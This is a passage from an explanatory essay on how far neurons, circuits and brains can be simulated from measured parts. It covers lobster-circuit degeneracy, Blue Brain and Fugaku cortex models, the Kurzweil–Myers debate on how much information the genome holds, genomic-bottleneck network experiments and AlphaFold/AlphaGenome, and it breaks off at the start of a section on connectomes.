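A simulation shows only which settings would work, and real lobsters may use few of them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether searching a database of models can settle how animals build their circuits. Real neurons do vary, but less than the simulated ones. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron in 22 crabs, and each varied three- or fourfold across the animals, far less than the range in the simulations. Prinz and colleagues also pointed out that a real circuit has to keep working when neuromodulators change its properties, which probably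 rules out some of the settings that passed their test.

The rhythm can be explained by a pacemaker, rebound from inhibition, and one neuron recovering faster than another, without any exact molecular values. At least for this circuit, that counts against the claim that understanding the genome and proteome must come first. Degeneracy also makes Brenner's inverse problem harder, because nobody can work out the settings from the rhythm alone. A physiologist has to measure a particular lobster to find out how it makes its rhythm.

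### An average neuron that does not work

When animals differ, a neuron model built from their average measurements can behave unlike the neuron in any of them. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) had already shown this in simulations, in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They gave 2,000 model neurons random amounts of five types of channel and sorted them by how they fired. Many fired in bursts, and 164 of these fired exactly one spike per burst. The team treated the 164 as if they were recordings of the same neuron in 164 animals, but a model neuron built from their average conductances fired three spikes per burst.

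To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium channels to start it and enough potassium channels of a particular type to reset the voltage after the first. A neuron that is short of either fires only once. One of the 164, for example, had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another had 50 and 100. A neuron halfway between them, with 225 and 60, may well have enough of both. One simulated neuron close to that point fired more than one spike, though its other channels differed too. On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average falls in the empty space inside it.

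The team also built 500 neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% of them fired one spike per burst. Averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes. But the usual statistics can't be used to tell when averaging will fail, because each conductance has an unremarkable distribution on its own. Golowasch and colleagues recommended measuring several components together in the same animal.

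This makes the measurement claim more demanding. A catalogue of the average amount of each channel in each type of neuron, compiled from many animals, may not be enough to build a working neuron. Modellers also need to know which amounts occur together. But they may not need every quantity equally. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in a population of models of the same crustacean circuit, the rhythm tolerates changes in synaptic strength better than changes in the neurons' own channels. At least in this circuit, a wiring diagram would therefore leave out the channels, which matter more to the rhythm.

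### Circuits that match until something changes

Two neurons that fire alike can respond differently to a neuromodulator, because it acts on particular channels and the neurons have different numbers of them. Fyon and Drion (2026) tested this in *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function*, using 200 model neurons that all fired steadily despite having very different channels.

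They first applied a fixed change to two of the channel types, chosen to make a neuron switch from steady firing to bursts, and it worked in the whole population. But neurons also regulate themselves over hours or days. In the model, each neuron tracked its average calcium level and made fewer channels of every type if the level was too high. Bursting let in more calcium, so the neurons made fewer channels, in the proportions that had suited steady firing. This upset the balance of channels that bursting depended on. Some neurons kept bursting, some burst irregularly and some stopped, though calcium returned to normal in all of them.

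The outcome was much better when the neuromodulator's effect depended on what each neuron was doing. The model calculated how far each neuron's two channel types had to change to produce bursts, and kept correcting them as the slower regulation went on. Nearly the same firing pattern then lasted in all 200 neurons. Fyon and Drion think real neuromodulators behave more like this, because they act through chains of reactions inside the cell that respond to its activity. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) gives related evidence from simulated networks. The same kind of adjustment switched 200 networks from a gallop to a trot without changing any connections, although some conductances differed fivefold.

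Fyon and Drion also removed one type of channel at a time from bursting neurons. Removing the H channel stopped none of them from bursting. Removing a type of calcium channel stopped half of them, but all recovered once they had adjusted. Removing the fast sodium channel stopped every neuron for good, because nothing else in the cell can start a spike quickly enough. So degeneracy does not cover every protein.

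Evidence from living neurons is more reassuring than these models. *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* reports that high doses of neuromodulators made the output of the LP neuron in crabs more alike from one animal to the next. Evolution has presumably removed animals whose circuits failed when their own chemistry changed, but it has had less chance to prepare them for drugs or unusual conditions. In the simulations in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, some neurons behave alike at one concentration of potassium in the surrounding fluid but differently at another.

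So a model can pass every test on an undisturbed circuit and still be wrong about what a drug will do.

### The promise of a simulated brain

In 2005, while Marder's laboratory was studying three-neuron circuits, the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) to reconstruct brain tissue in a supercomputer, neuron by neuron. He said in a 2009 talk that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his much larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of two flagship research programmes. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was due to receive €1 billion.

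Markram thought that measurements of the parts constrain one another, so a computer could fill in most of what nobody had measured. This idea differed from both the derivation claim and the prerequisite claim. If he was right, researchers would build a faithful model first and gain understanding by experimenting on it.

Many neuroscientists thought it was too early to simulate a whole human brain. Peter Dayan, a theorist in London, called the attempt radically premature. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred more soon signed it. Zachary Mainen in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget in Geneva helped organise it. The letter was prompted by a new plan that dropped research on cognition from the project's core, which the signatories took as a sign that its goals had become too narrow. They asked for an independent review of the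 project's science and management, and said they would boycott the project if the Commission did not act.

The letter was partly about money and control, but it also raised the question that Jonas and Kording would soon ask about the microchip. If nobody knows what a piece of cortex computes, it is hard to say which details a model needs or when it is finished. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and the three-person board that Markram led gave up control of the project.

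### A piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain's main result appeared that October. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a digital copy of a piece of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in the area that handles touch to the hind limb. The piece had a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres, about a third the size of a pinhead, and contained roughly 31,000 neurons connected by 37 million synapses.

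The measurements came mostly from slices of living brain. Over many years the team had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons and filled them with dye. About 2,000 were stained well enough to classify by shape, and the team digitally traced 1,009 of those. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape and layer, and into 207 types when they also considered how each neuron fired. They did not sort them by genes or proteins, because they had too little data.

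To simulate the neurons' electrical behaviour, the team spread models of 13 classes of ion channel over each traced shape. An algorithm searched for the channel densities that best reproduced features of the recorded firing, such as the height and frequency of the spikes, so the densities were fitted rather than counted. The team then tested the model neurons with stimuli they had not used for the fitting, and kept the roughly 40% that responded within the range seen in real cells.

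The synapses required much more guesswork. The 55 types of neuron could form 1,941 kinds of connection, and nobody had measured the strength of most of them. The team filled the gaps with rules:

- A computer program packed the neurons into the volume and found where their branches came close together. It then removed contacts until the number of synapses per connection and their spacing along the axons matched the available measurements.
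- Five rules determined how a synapse changes when a neuron fires repeatedly. One of them, for example, is that connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, always weaken.
- Where no strength had ever been measured, the synapse received the average for its broad class, such as excitatory neurons connecting to other excitatory neurons.

Some of these guesses were accurate. The team predicted about 184 million synapses in the volume, including those from neurons elsewhere in the brain, and a separate count with an electron microscope gave 182 million. For ten kinds of connection that the team had held back for testing, the simulated responses correlated with the measured ones at 0.6, which is decent but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

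The most interesting test concerned calcium. Physiologists usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice the calcium of the fluid in a living brain. At that level, the simulated tissue produced slow bursts that swept through all the layers about once a second, as real slices do. When Markram and colleagues lowered the calcium towards its natural level, the bursts vanished and the neurons fired irregularly. They then tried this on real slices and saw the same change. In the model, this happens because calcium increases transmitter release by different amounts at excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Lowering the calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifted the balance towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. A theorist could have suggested this without simulating 31,000 detailed neurons, but the model did make a correct prediction that nobody had built into it.

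Markram and colleagues say that the simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". They did not adjust the behaviour of the whole tissue to fit the experiments, but they did tune the parts. For example, they raised the published strengths of excitatory synapses about threefold because the simulated responses were otherwise too small, and argued that the original measurements had been too low.

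The reconstruction is the best-known attempt to build a piece of brain from the bottom up, and it used almost no information about genes and hardly more about proteins. Its channel densities were chosen to match the neurons' firing. Because of degeneracy, other densities would probably have fitted as well, and a neuron with the wrong ones could respond wrongly to dopamine. The model also performed no task, so it could show how activity spreads through a piece of cortex but not how a rat recognises what its foot is touching.

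### How the two projects ended

After 2015 the Human Brain Project shifted effort from simulating a whole brain to atlases, software and computing services. It ended in September 2023. By then 155 institutions in 19 countries had taken part, according to Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Nobody had simulated a human brain in the sense Markram described in 2009.

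A panel of experts assessed the project for the European Commission (2024). EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* summarizes their verdict as that the project "significantly advanced neuroscience". EBRAINS is not a neutral source, because it is the service the project left behind. It offers brain data, atlases and simulation tools, and has funding for 2024 to 2026. The description is fair if the project's aim was to build tools.

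Blue Brain continued separately, with Swiss government funding, until the end of 2024. Its closing statement lists completed algorithms for placing neurons, growing their branches, connecting them, and simulating regions up to a whole mouse brain. The algorithms run to more than 18 million lines of code, and an independent foundation now offers them to other researchers.

Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that in 2024 "mission accomplished" meant overcoming most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains. This is a claim about method, and a much smaller goal than reconstructing a human brain. The project ended before anyone had established whether the reconstructed mouse brain works like a real one.

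### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute announced the largest simulation of this detailed kind so far. Its leaders included Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo and Anton Arkhipov in Seattle. The team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. As in the Blue Brain model, each neuron had a branching shape and ion channels that produced its voltage. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute, which is fast for a model of this size.

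The achievement was in computing. The team checked that their program solved the equations correctly by comparing it with an established simulator, and measured how its speed grew as they added processors. They did not test whether the simulated cortex behaved like a living mouse's, for example by comparing its responses to an image with recordings. The model also left out learning and neuromodulators. A match with a real mouse would have been surprising, because nobody had measured most of the 26 billion synaptic strengths.

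Simpler models can be easier to test. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a simulation of one hemisphere with 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses. Each cortical area is represented by a patch about a millimetre wide. The modellers filled gaps in the human data with patterns found in other species, then compared the simulated activity with brain scans and with recordings from neurons in the human frontal cortex. The model reproduced some aspects of resting activity, but only after they strengthened the synapses between areas, so the match is weak.

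Arkhipov also co-authored the brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which had appeared shortly before. They identify memory and the speed of connections between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain, but consider the shortage of data more fundamental. Recordings of undisturbed activity often aren't enough to determine a model's parameters, as the lobster circuits suggest, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence chosen neurons and see what happens. Researchers very rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings from the same animal. Fruit fly modellers had a complete wiring diagram by 2024, which gave them a much better starting point.

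### One cell, molecule by molecule

None of these simulations includes most of a neuron's molecules. The Fugaku model represents an ion channel as an equation for a current, and its cells don't make proteins or metabolize sugar. If a brain model must include the whole proteome, it matters how much computing it takes to simulate one cell that way. Biologists have done this for the simplest cell they could make.

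JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium with a synthetic genome, from which scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed almost every gene the cell could do without. It has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins, and is about 400 nanometres across. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has built a model of it in which proteins, RNA and ribosomes move around in three dimensions and react at rates taken largely from experiments, while the cell copies its DNA and feeds itself. In 2022 the group published a simulation of the first 20 minutes of the cell's life. The latest version, from 2026, covers the whole cell cycle, about 105 minutes, from a newborn cell to two daughters. A run took up to six days on graphics processors.

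That is about 80 times slower than real time, for a cell with tens of thousands of protein molecules. The body of a cortical neuron might be 15 micrometres across, with about 50,000 times the volume and several billion protein molecules, encoded by more than 10,000 genes. If computing time grew in proportion to volume, the same hardware would need more than 800 years to simulate 105 minutes in one cell body, without the dendrites and axon, where nearly all the synapses are. A supercomputer would be much faster, but a human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and a memory can take more than 105 minutes to stabilise.

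| Simulation | Size | What the modellers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster circuit, 2004 | 3 neurons, 20 million versions | Rhythms of 99 lobsters |
| Rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 neurons, 37 million synapses | Slices, and some recordings from living animals |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Another simulator |
| JCVI-syn3A, 2026 | 1 bacterium, 493 genes | Growth, RNA lifetimes and ribosome counts in real cells |

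Even the model of the bacterium is simplified. It treats most molecules as particles that move between the cubes of a grid and react with a certain probability. As Brenner recommended, it keeps a protein's function and leaves out its structure. A model of every atom in the cell would include several billion atoms, and computers can simulate a system that large for only a tiny fraction of a second of the cell's life.

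The model also shows that simulating a cell does not require understanding all of its proteins. When biologists first worked out the metabolism of JCVI-syn3A, the functions of about 90 of its protein-coding genes were still unclear. The simulated cell uses energy to make those proteins too, but the modellers could not assign them any function.

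## 2010: Kurzweil, Myers and the information in the genome

If simulating one neuron molecule by molecule would take centuries, a usable model of the brain has to be much shorter than a list of its molecules. In August 2010, at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, Ray Kurzweil argued that the genome sets a surprisingly low limit on how complicated the brain's design can be. Myers attacked the talk within days. The exchange was bad-tempered, but it is easier to follow as two separate questions: whether anyone can work out the brain from the genome, and how much information the genome can hold.

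### The talk and the replies

Ganapati reported the talk for Wired in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. Kurzweil's premise was that the genome contains the design of the brain. Each of the genome's three billion base pairs is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, which makes the whole sequence six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes (750 million, more exactly). Much of the sequence is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that lossless compression, which shortens a file reversibly, would cut it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and converted those 25 million bytes into about a million lines of code. Terrence Sejnowski, who later objected to comparing the brain with a microchip, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

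Myers called the premise "utterly false". He wrote, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." He argued that the programme is development, in which billions of cells switch genes on and off in response to their neighbours, their surroundings and their own past. Deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating all of that. His example was RHEB, a small protein that helps to control how cells grow. RHEB switches on a group of proteins called mTORC1, which starts protein production, and inhibits some of the activity of a related group. Biologists could not learn this from RHEB's sequence, so they altered one protein and measured what happened to others. Myers concluded that nobody will simulate a whole brain without knowing "precisely and in complete detail" how RHEB works, and then how all the other proteins work.

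Myers rejected the derivation claim but replaced it with a strict form of the prerequisite claim, at least for simulation. Later simulations count against the strict form. Markram's rat cortex and the simulated bacterium both matched some experiments, although the modellers left out or could not explain many of the proteins. Neither simulation covers a whole brain. A model that learned over several days would need something to stand in for RHEB, because lasting memories need new proteins, but a single rate might be enough, such as how much protein a synapse gets after a given signal.

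Myers quotes Kurzweil's reply at length in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. Kurzweil said he had predicted that the brain's basic principles would be understood in two decades, not one. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) gives the corrected date, 2030. More importantly, Kurzweil said his argument about the genome was not "a proposed strategy" for working out the brain, which he meant to do by studying the brain itself. He said he had cited the genome's size only to show that nobody would need trillions of lines of code.

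Kurzweil had already made this argument in July 2001, when he replied to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge. He estimated there that the brain's wiring holds a million times more information than the genome. He explained the difference by saying that the genome specifies processes that begin with a lot of randomness and organise themselves as a person encounters the world, which is fairly close to what Myers told him nine years later. His argument changed less than his estimate of the genome's useful content, which he put at 23 million bytes in 2001, 12 million in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) and 50 million in 2010.

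### What the numbers come to

The genome does not compress as Kurzweil described. His main example of repetition was Alu, a sequence of about 300 letters with hundreds of thousands of copies in the genome. But the copies have accumulated different mutations over millions of years, and a lossless file has to record every difference. The best programs compress the genome from 2 bits per base pair to about 1.6, or some 600 million bytes in total.

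A better argument gives nearly the same figure as Kurzweil's. Most of the genome seems to do little that matters to the organism. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved about a tenth of the human sequence, or 75 million of its 750 million bytes. The protein-coding parts, about 2% of the genome, make up 15 million of those. So 50 million bytes is a reasonable guess at the size of the functional part. Kurzweil attributed half of this information to the brain, which is harder to defend because most of the genes that neurons use also have functions elsewhere in the body.

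Myers got his own sums wrong. He wrote that Kurzweil's scheme would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes. RHEB has 184 amino acids, and three DNA letters specify each of them, which makes

184 × 3 × 2 = 1,104 bits, or 138 bytes.

Kurzweil's overall ratio of 800 to 50 would compress the gene for RHEB to about 9 bytes. Myers probably allowed one byte per amino acid and divided by 16, since this also gives the 8 bytes he quotes for another protein, FABP7, which has 132 amino acids. But the same ratio doesn't apply to every part of the genome, because nearly all the savings come from repeats and nonfunctional sequence. The gene for RHEB is neither, so it would still take up roughly 100 bytes. Myers's objection holds at any of these sizes, because the bytes record only the order of the amino acids, and what RHEB does depends on the proteins around it.

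The brain's wiring is on a different scale. Suppose someone numbers all 86 billion neurons. Naming any one of them then takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. A list that gives the target of each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> or so synapses therefore takes

10<sup>14</sup> × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 450 trillion bytes.

That is 600,000 times the size of the genome, not counting the strengths of the synapses. Ignoring the order of the entries for each neuron would shorten the list by only about a quarter. The genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them.

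| What someone has to store | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Protein-coding part of the genome | 15 million |
| Kurzweil's figure for the brain's design | 25 million |
| Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome | 50 million |
| Whole genome at 2 bits per base pair | 750 million |
| List of the brain's synapses | 450 trillion |

This does not hold for every animal. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for *C. elegans*. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits. It has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which needs at most 302², or about 90,000 bits, so the genome has room for more than 2,000 copies. But nobody has found such a table in the genome, and the worm's wiring also seems to depend on rules of growth, such as the *unc-5* receptor steering fibres away from the belly.

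### What the limit applies to

Myers denied that the size of the genome limits anything. He argued that a process can start with a little information and then add more, so the result can be more complicated than the starting information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and claims that making Microsoft Word takes no more information than that.

Computer scientists have a measure that helps here. They define the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that definition, a process that follows fixed rules adds essentially nothing, because the starting information and the rules are already a program for the result. A particular person's brain can then be no more complicated than everything that went into making it:

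K(brain) ≤ G + D + E + N

Here K(brain) is the brain's complexity and G is the information in the genome. D, the decoder, is whatever turns the genome into an animal. E is what the brain takes in from outside, and N is chance events during growth, such as which of two fibres reached a cell first. Microsoft Word belongs under E, because programmers write it and someone loads it onto the computer. So Myers's comparison works for what people learn but not for what they are born with.

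Commenters on the essay *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argue over the same point. One uses the example of Minecraft, a game that builds a landscape from a short number called a seed. The landscape looks far more complicated than the seed, but a player who wants a particular useful arrangement at a particular spot, and needs 100 bits to describe it, will have to try about 2<sup>100</sup> seeds to find it. Similarly, growth can produce a great deal of detail from a short genome, but it cannot produce many specific, useful connections unless the genome or something else specifies them.

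The neurologist Steven Novella raised a more serious problem in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in a brain before it interacts with its environment, and Novella replied that every brain interacts with its environment as it develops. The visual cortex needs visual input, for example, and seeing depth requires practice with both eyes. Novella is right that E is never zero. But some of what he counts as the brain's environment is the rest of the body, which also grows from the genome. A ferret's eyes shape the visual relay in its brain without adding anything to G. An artificial brain could also learn what every young animal learns from light and gravity. Kurzweil said in his talk that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until somebody trained it.

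The decoder is harder to assess, because DNA alone builds nothing. One commenter guesses, surely correctly, that a lizard's DNA in a human egg and womb would not produce a lizard. The egg supplies the machinery that reads the genes, and the mother supplies warmth, food and hormones. But Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins. Much of the decoder is therefore a product of the same genome one generation earlier, and the rest is mostly chemistry and physics, whose basic laws can be stated briefly. A list of how many copies the egg has of each of 10,000 proteins, to two digits, would need less than 10,000 bytes. Describing where the proteins are in the egg, which also matters, would take more.

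Kurzweil was probably roughly right about how much *specific* innate design a brain can have, and his critics were probably right that this design is a small part of what is in an adult's head. Neither conclusion supports the derivation claim. Knowing the maximum length of a description doesn't help anyone find it, and Kurzweil never explained how to find the right million lines.

### The genomic bottleneck

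Anthony Zador did this calculation in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) because he wanted to explain how animals can do so much so soon after birth, when artificial networks needed enormous numbers of examples. He rounded the number of neurons up to 100 billion, which gave 37 bits per synapse, and found that the genome was about a million times too small to list the connections. He called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

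Some abilities are clearly inherited through the genome. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador suggested that the genome's limited capacity even helps, because a genome too small to store every detail can keep only wiring rules that work in many situations. He added that evolution could have given humans a bigger genome, since the marbled lungfish has one 40 times larger, but this is weak evidence because very large genomes consist mostly of repeated sequences.

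Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea with a large artificial network that did the task and a much smaller one that stood in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label, ten binary digits long in the simplest experiment. The small network received the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the large network's wiring one connection at a time. The team trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle 500 times in the simplest experiment.

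In that experiment, the networks read handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters and the small one had 1,973, which is 322 times fewer. A large network built from those 1,973 numbers recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, against 98% for a fully trained one. When the small network had only 613 parameters, the score was still 79%. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, the score fell to 10%, the same as guessing, so the pattern of strengths mattered and not just their range. For colour photographs of objects such as cats and aeroplanes, 92-fold compression gave 76% before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. Compression worked best on the video game BeamRider, which the network still played almost perfectly at about 3,500-fold compression.

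The networks with innate wiring started ahead of randomly wired ones but did not learn faster, improving along the same curve. The rules did not always transfer to a new task. A network with innate wiring for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random one. Wiring from the photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original connections would have, with 92 times fewer parameters. A simulated cheetah with compressed wiring ran normally from the start, while uncompressed networks often learned to slide on their backs or tumble forward on their heads. This fits Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck keeps what is general and discards odd tricks.

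These experiments show that a short rule can specify a network with real abilities, but they are much less informative about how brains do it. The compression was hundreds or thousands of times short of what a human brain would need, though Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the size of the smallest possible rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Their method also passes on what the large network has learned to the next generation, which they concede evolution does not do. Their small network is also deterministic. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version that is closer to real growth because it stores a range of strengths for each connection and picks one at random.

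A newer experiment bears on a question that Kurzweil and Myers never settled, which is how far a brain can be built from repeated modules. Kurzweil had defended his estimate by saying that the cerebellum repeats one small module about ten billion times, and the cortex a more complicated one about a billion times. Myers answered that pyramidal neurons share a general form but each is unique, and that a brain of identical copies would not work. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from modules of 20 to 80 neurons for tasks that require remembering a string of digits. Each time the string got longer, they added a copy of the module with identical internal wiring. But some of the group had found earlier that the wiring between modules could not simply be copied.

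The number of links to train individually grew quickly, because each new module of 80 neurons added 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them. Hamidi and colleagues trained a small network to generate the links from the positions of the two neurons and the number of the module. Its size hardly grew as the task got harder, and the resulting networks solved problems up to 40 digits long. With smaller modules, they also tolerated random changes to the links better than networks with individually trained links. So Myers was right, at least in this case, that exact copies are not enough, but a short rule can generate the differences between copies, as Kurzweil's argument requires.

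### Short rules that are hard to understand

The 1,973 numbers that produce a digit-reading network would fit on a few printed pages. A reader could not learn from those pages how the network recognises a seven, or even that it has anything to do with digits. To find out, a researcher would have to build the large network and study it.

A more extreme example is a row of cells, each black or white, in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that one such rule, number 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row. It follows that, although the rule is simple, no general method can predict what every starting row will eventually do.

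In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that the information in a neural network, biological or artificial, has to unfold step by step, which takes time and energy, and that there are no shortcuts. On this view, a scientist who had the genome would have to let a brain grow from it, in an embryo or in a very large simulation, to find out what it specifies. This is probably the best argument against the derivation claim, because it holds even if the genome is short and the scientist knows all the relevant chemistry.

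But Hiesinger's argument does not make brains incomprehensible. Although Rule 110's behavior can't be predicted in general, many of its patterns are regular and easy to describe. Development is much more orderly than Rule 110's worst cases, since nearly everyone ends up with a cerebellum in the same place. Guillery didn't need to simulate an embryo to work out how the eyes shape the visual relay. Researchers can also study the brain after development has already done the computation, as Stent's group did with the leech. Having to grow a brain to get one therefore doesn't prevent researchers from understanding the result at the level of cells and circuits.

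Mitchell and Cheney, a geneticist and a computer scientist, offer the most detailed recent account of what the genome contains. They reject the word "blueprint" because the parts of a blueprint match the parts of the building, and they think "program" suggests a neat list of instructions that nobody has found. They instead compare the genome to an autoencoder, a kind of neural network. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses compresses each picture into a few numbers, then rebuilds a picture from them. It can then generate new horses from new values of those numbers. A single number usually doesn't correspond to a leg or a tail, because each number affects many features and each feature depends on many numbers.

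In the comparison, evolution does the compressing, the DNA sequence is the narrow layer, and the cells of the embryo rebuild the animal. Unlike the machine, the embryo has to build its own decoder as it goes, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently. The genome also doesn't have to encode how proteins fold or membranes stretch. Chemistry and physics determine that, and the genome only steers them, much as a recipe relies on the chemistry of baking without describing it.

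This account fits the results of the large genetic studies. If thousands of variants each shift a shared set of controls slightly, a trait such as the liability to schizophrenia should depend on many small effects spread across the genome, and most variants should affect several traits. The account is also consistent with Stent's view that genes don't correspond part by part to the nervous system, but it doesn't treat the genome as just one cause among others. In places it is closer to Myers than to Kurzweil, since Myers also called the genome data and development the program that uses it. So far, though, it mostly explains facts that geneticists already knew. Mitchell and Cheney list as an open question which physical elements of the genome make up the model, and until somebody answers it, nobody can use the comparison to calculate anything about a particular brain.

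### How the forecasts turned out

Myers ended his first article by predicting that, by 2020, nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of what the protein does. He also predicted that nobody would have worked out all the functions and interactions of the brain's proteins by experiment. Both predictions were correct, but they were very safe.

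Myers also described predicting how a protein folds as an essential first step that biologists had not solved. Late in 2020 the AlphaFold program from Google DeepMind predicted the structures of most proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The step that looked hardest to many biologists was therefore solved just before Myers's deadline, but his forecast still held because knowing a protein's shape is not the same as knowing its function. AlphaFold can predict the shape of RHEB, and newer versions can help to predict how it fits against a partner. The shape does not reveal how much RHEB a neuron makes, when it makes it, or what happens to a synapse when the amount doubles.

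Programs have also become better at predicting how cells use the genome. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) describes a DeepMind program that reads a million letters of DNA at a time. It predicts thousands of laboratory measurements of that stretch, including how strongly cells express its genes and how accessible the DNA is to the proteins that read it. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026), AlphaGenome matched or beat earlier programs in 25 of 26 tests. Kohli and Avsec announced predictions for every possible single-letter change in the human genome in *AlphaGenome Atlas* (September 2026). There are about nine billion such changes, three for each position.

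This is useful for following up the genetic studies of schizophrenia, because a geneticist can now use the program to predict which of several neighbouring variants is likely to change a gene's output, and in which tissue, before doing any experiment. But the program doesn't explain its predictions, and Scientific American still called it a mystery exactly how this DNA controls gene activity.

Neither program supports the derivation claim as much as it may seem to. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory, and AlphaGenome learned from measurements of living cells. Both learned how the decoder behaves from these data rather than working out from the laws of physics what a molecule or a cell would do, so their success depends on the kind of experimental biology that Myers said nobody could skip. They do weaken his stricter demand,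 because researchers can now estimate many molecular facts well without a new experiment on each protein.

Kurzweil's forecasts are harder to judge. In 2002 he called a detailed model of the human brain within 25 years, by 2027, a conservative scenario. Econlib (2005) quotes an interview in which he expected effective models of the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. At the end of 2026, three years after the Human Brain Project closed, nobody has a detailed or effective model of the whole human brain. His date for understanding the basic principles, about 2030, is still to come. Skepticblog pointed out in 2010 that the target was vague enough for him to claim success at almost any time.

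### Capable AI without a theory of the brain

Kurzweil wanted to reverse-engineer the brain largely because he thought AI needed it. In the 2005 interview he said engineers would get the software designs this way, and in 2001 he had expected the software around 2030. Very capable AI has arrived sooner, but engineers built it by training large networks of simple units on enormous amounts of text and other data, without a detailed model of any brain region or any information about the genome.

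Language models support Kurzweil on one point. The code that defines and trains a model is short, often a few thousand lines, while the finished model may contain hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Nearly everything it can do comes from the data. A small initial design and a lot of learning can therefore produce wide-ranging abilities, so the small size of the genome is no reason to think that brains need another, undiscovered source of information.

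Zador's 2019 claim that only a machine with a structure similar to the brain's could match human abilities now looks wrong for language and much of reasoning, unless "similar" covers any network of simple connected units. Fodor's guess that a machine without neurons could share some of a person's psychology has held up.

A language model learns from far more text than a child could hear in many lifetimes, so a child who learns to talk from much less presumably relies on something the model lacks. Zador proposes that this is wiring the child is born with, and a model that succeeds without such wiring cannot show whether he is right. Engineers have the model's short program and every number in the trained network, but they still have to run experiments on the network to find out how it adds two numbers. A neuroscientist with Kurzweil's million lines of code would probably have to do the same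 with a brain.

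## 2012 to 2026: what complete wiring diagrams have shown

The genome can encode rules for growing a brain's connections but is too small to list them all, so researchers have to map them in a developed brain. In 2012, the worm *C. elegans* was still the only animal for which biologists had a complete connectome, or wiring diagram. They have since mapped the fruit fly's brain and used the worm to test how much a wiring diagram explains.

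### Slicing, photographing and tracing

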